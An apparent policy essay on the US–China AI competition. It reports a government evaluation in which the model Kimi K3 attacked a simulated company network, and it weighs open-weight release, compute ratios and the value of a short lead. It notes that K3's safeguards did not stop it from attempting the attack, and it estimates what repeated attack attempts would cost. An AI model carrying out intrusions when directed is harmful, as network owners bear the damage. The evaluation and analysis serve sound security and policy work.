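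When UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack the simulated company network described earlier, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and Moonshot was due to publish the weights 11 days after the model's release.

The simulated network was easier than a real target because it had no active defenders and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

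Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 more cautiously. Security partners received it early and could use that time to find and repair weaknesses that the model might help attackers exploit. A staged release gives defenders extra time even if the safeguards are weak, but it helps only with software that someone repairs, and nobody can recall the weights after publication.

Chow lists restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in the US among the policies Washington has been considering. Such restrictions might win American labs some customers, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from downloading the same models abroad.

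If Chinese models follow the ECI trend, defenders will have had about 11 months to prepare by the time one reaches the overall level of Claude Mythos Preview. They may have longer for its most dangerous skills, because Chinese models have been weaker at hacking than at most other tasks. Companies that need a year to update their systems should still assume that attackers will soon have the capabilities of restricted American models.

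### What six months is worth

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Amodei's essay doesn't fully answer this question. An army benefits from a better model only after building it into its equipment and training people to use it, which can easily take longer than six months.

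In the economy, faster adoption can more than make up for a weaker model. Suppose American companies take 12 months to adopt a new model, while Chinese companies take three months to adopt one that is six months behind. The American companies would then be using technology 12 months behind the frontier, compared with nine months for the Chinese companies.

Computing power matters here too, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one. If China used half its compute for research and the US used the same amount, the compute left for other work would compare like this:

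(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17 to one

The result is nine to one if we use the five-to-one ratio we calculated for the end of 2025, which counts only five American companies. The US could therefore put far more AI to work, even if the two countries' models were equally good. But businesses might not find good uses for all of it, and customers might not pay for it.

How well extra attempts can make up for a weaker model depends on the task. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best American model in seven. If attempts are independent, K3 needs 22 for a 90% chance of at least one success, while the American model needs two. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so at K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, 22 attempts would cost at most $33,000. A patient attacker with a modest budget could therefore succeed with the weaker model, unless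 the first few failures alerted the target.

But running more copies of K3 probably wouldn't help much with the most serious attacks on Chrome's code, which K3 never managed in testing. A short lead is worth most on tasks like these, where the older model almost always fails and a single success is valuable. One example is finding a serious flaw before a rival does, and another could be making a discovery that speeds up AI research.

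The value of a month's lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI-assisted research doubled the speed of progress in both countries, a six-month lead would mean twice the difference in capability. Amodei wants labs to slow down because of that acceleration, but it also means that giving up a month of lead would sacrifice a larger advantage in capability.
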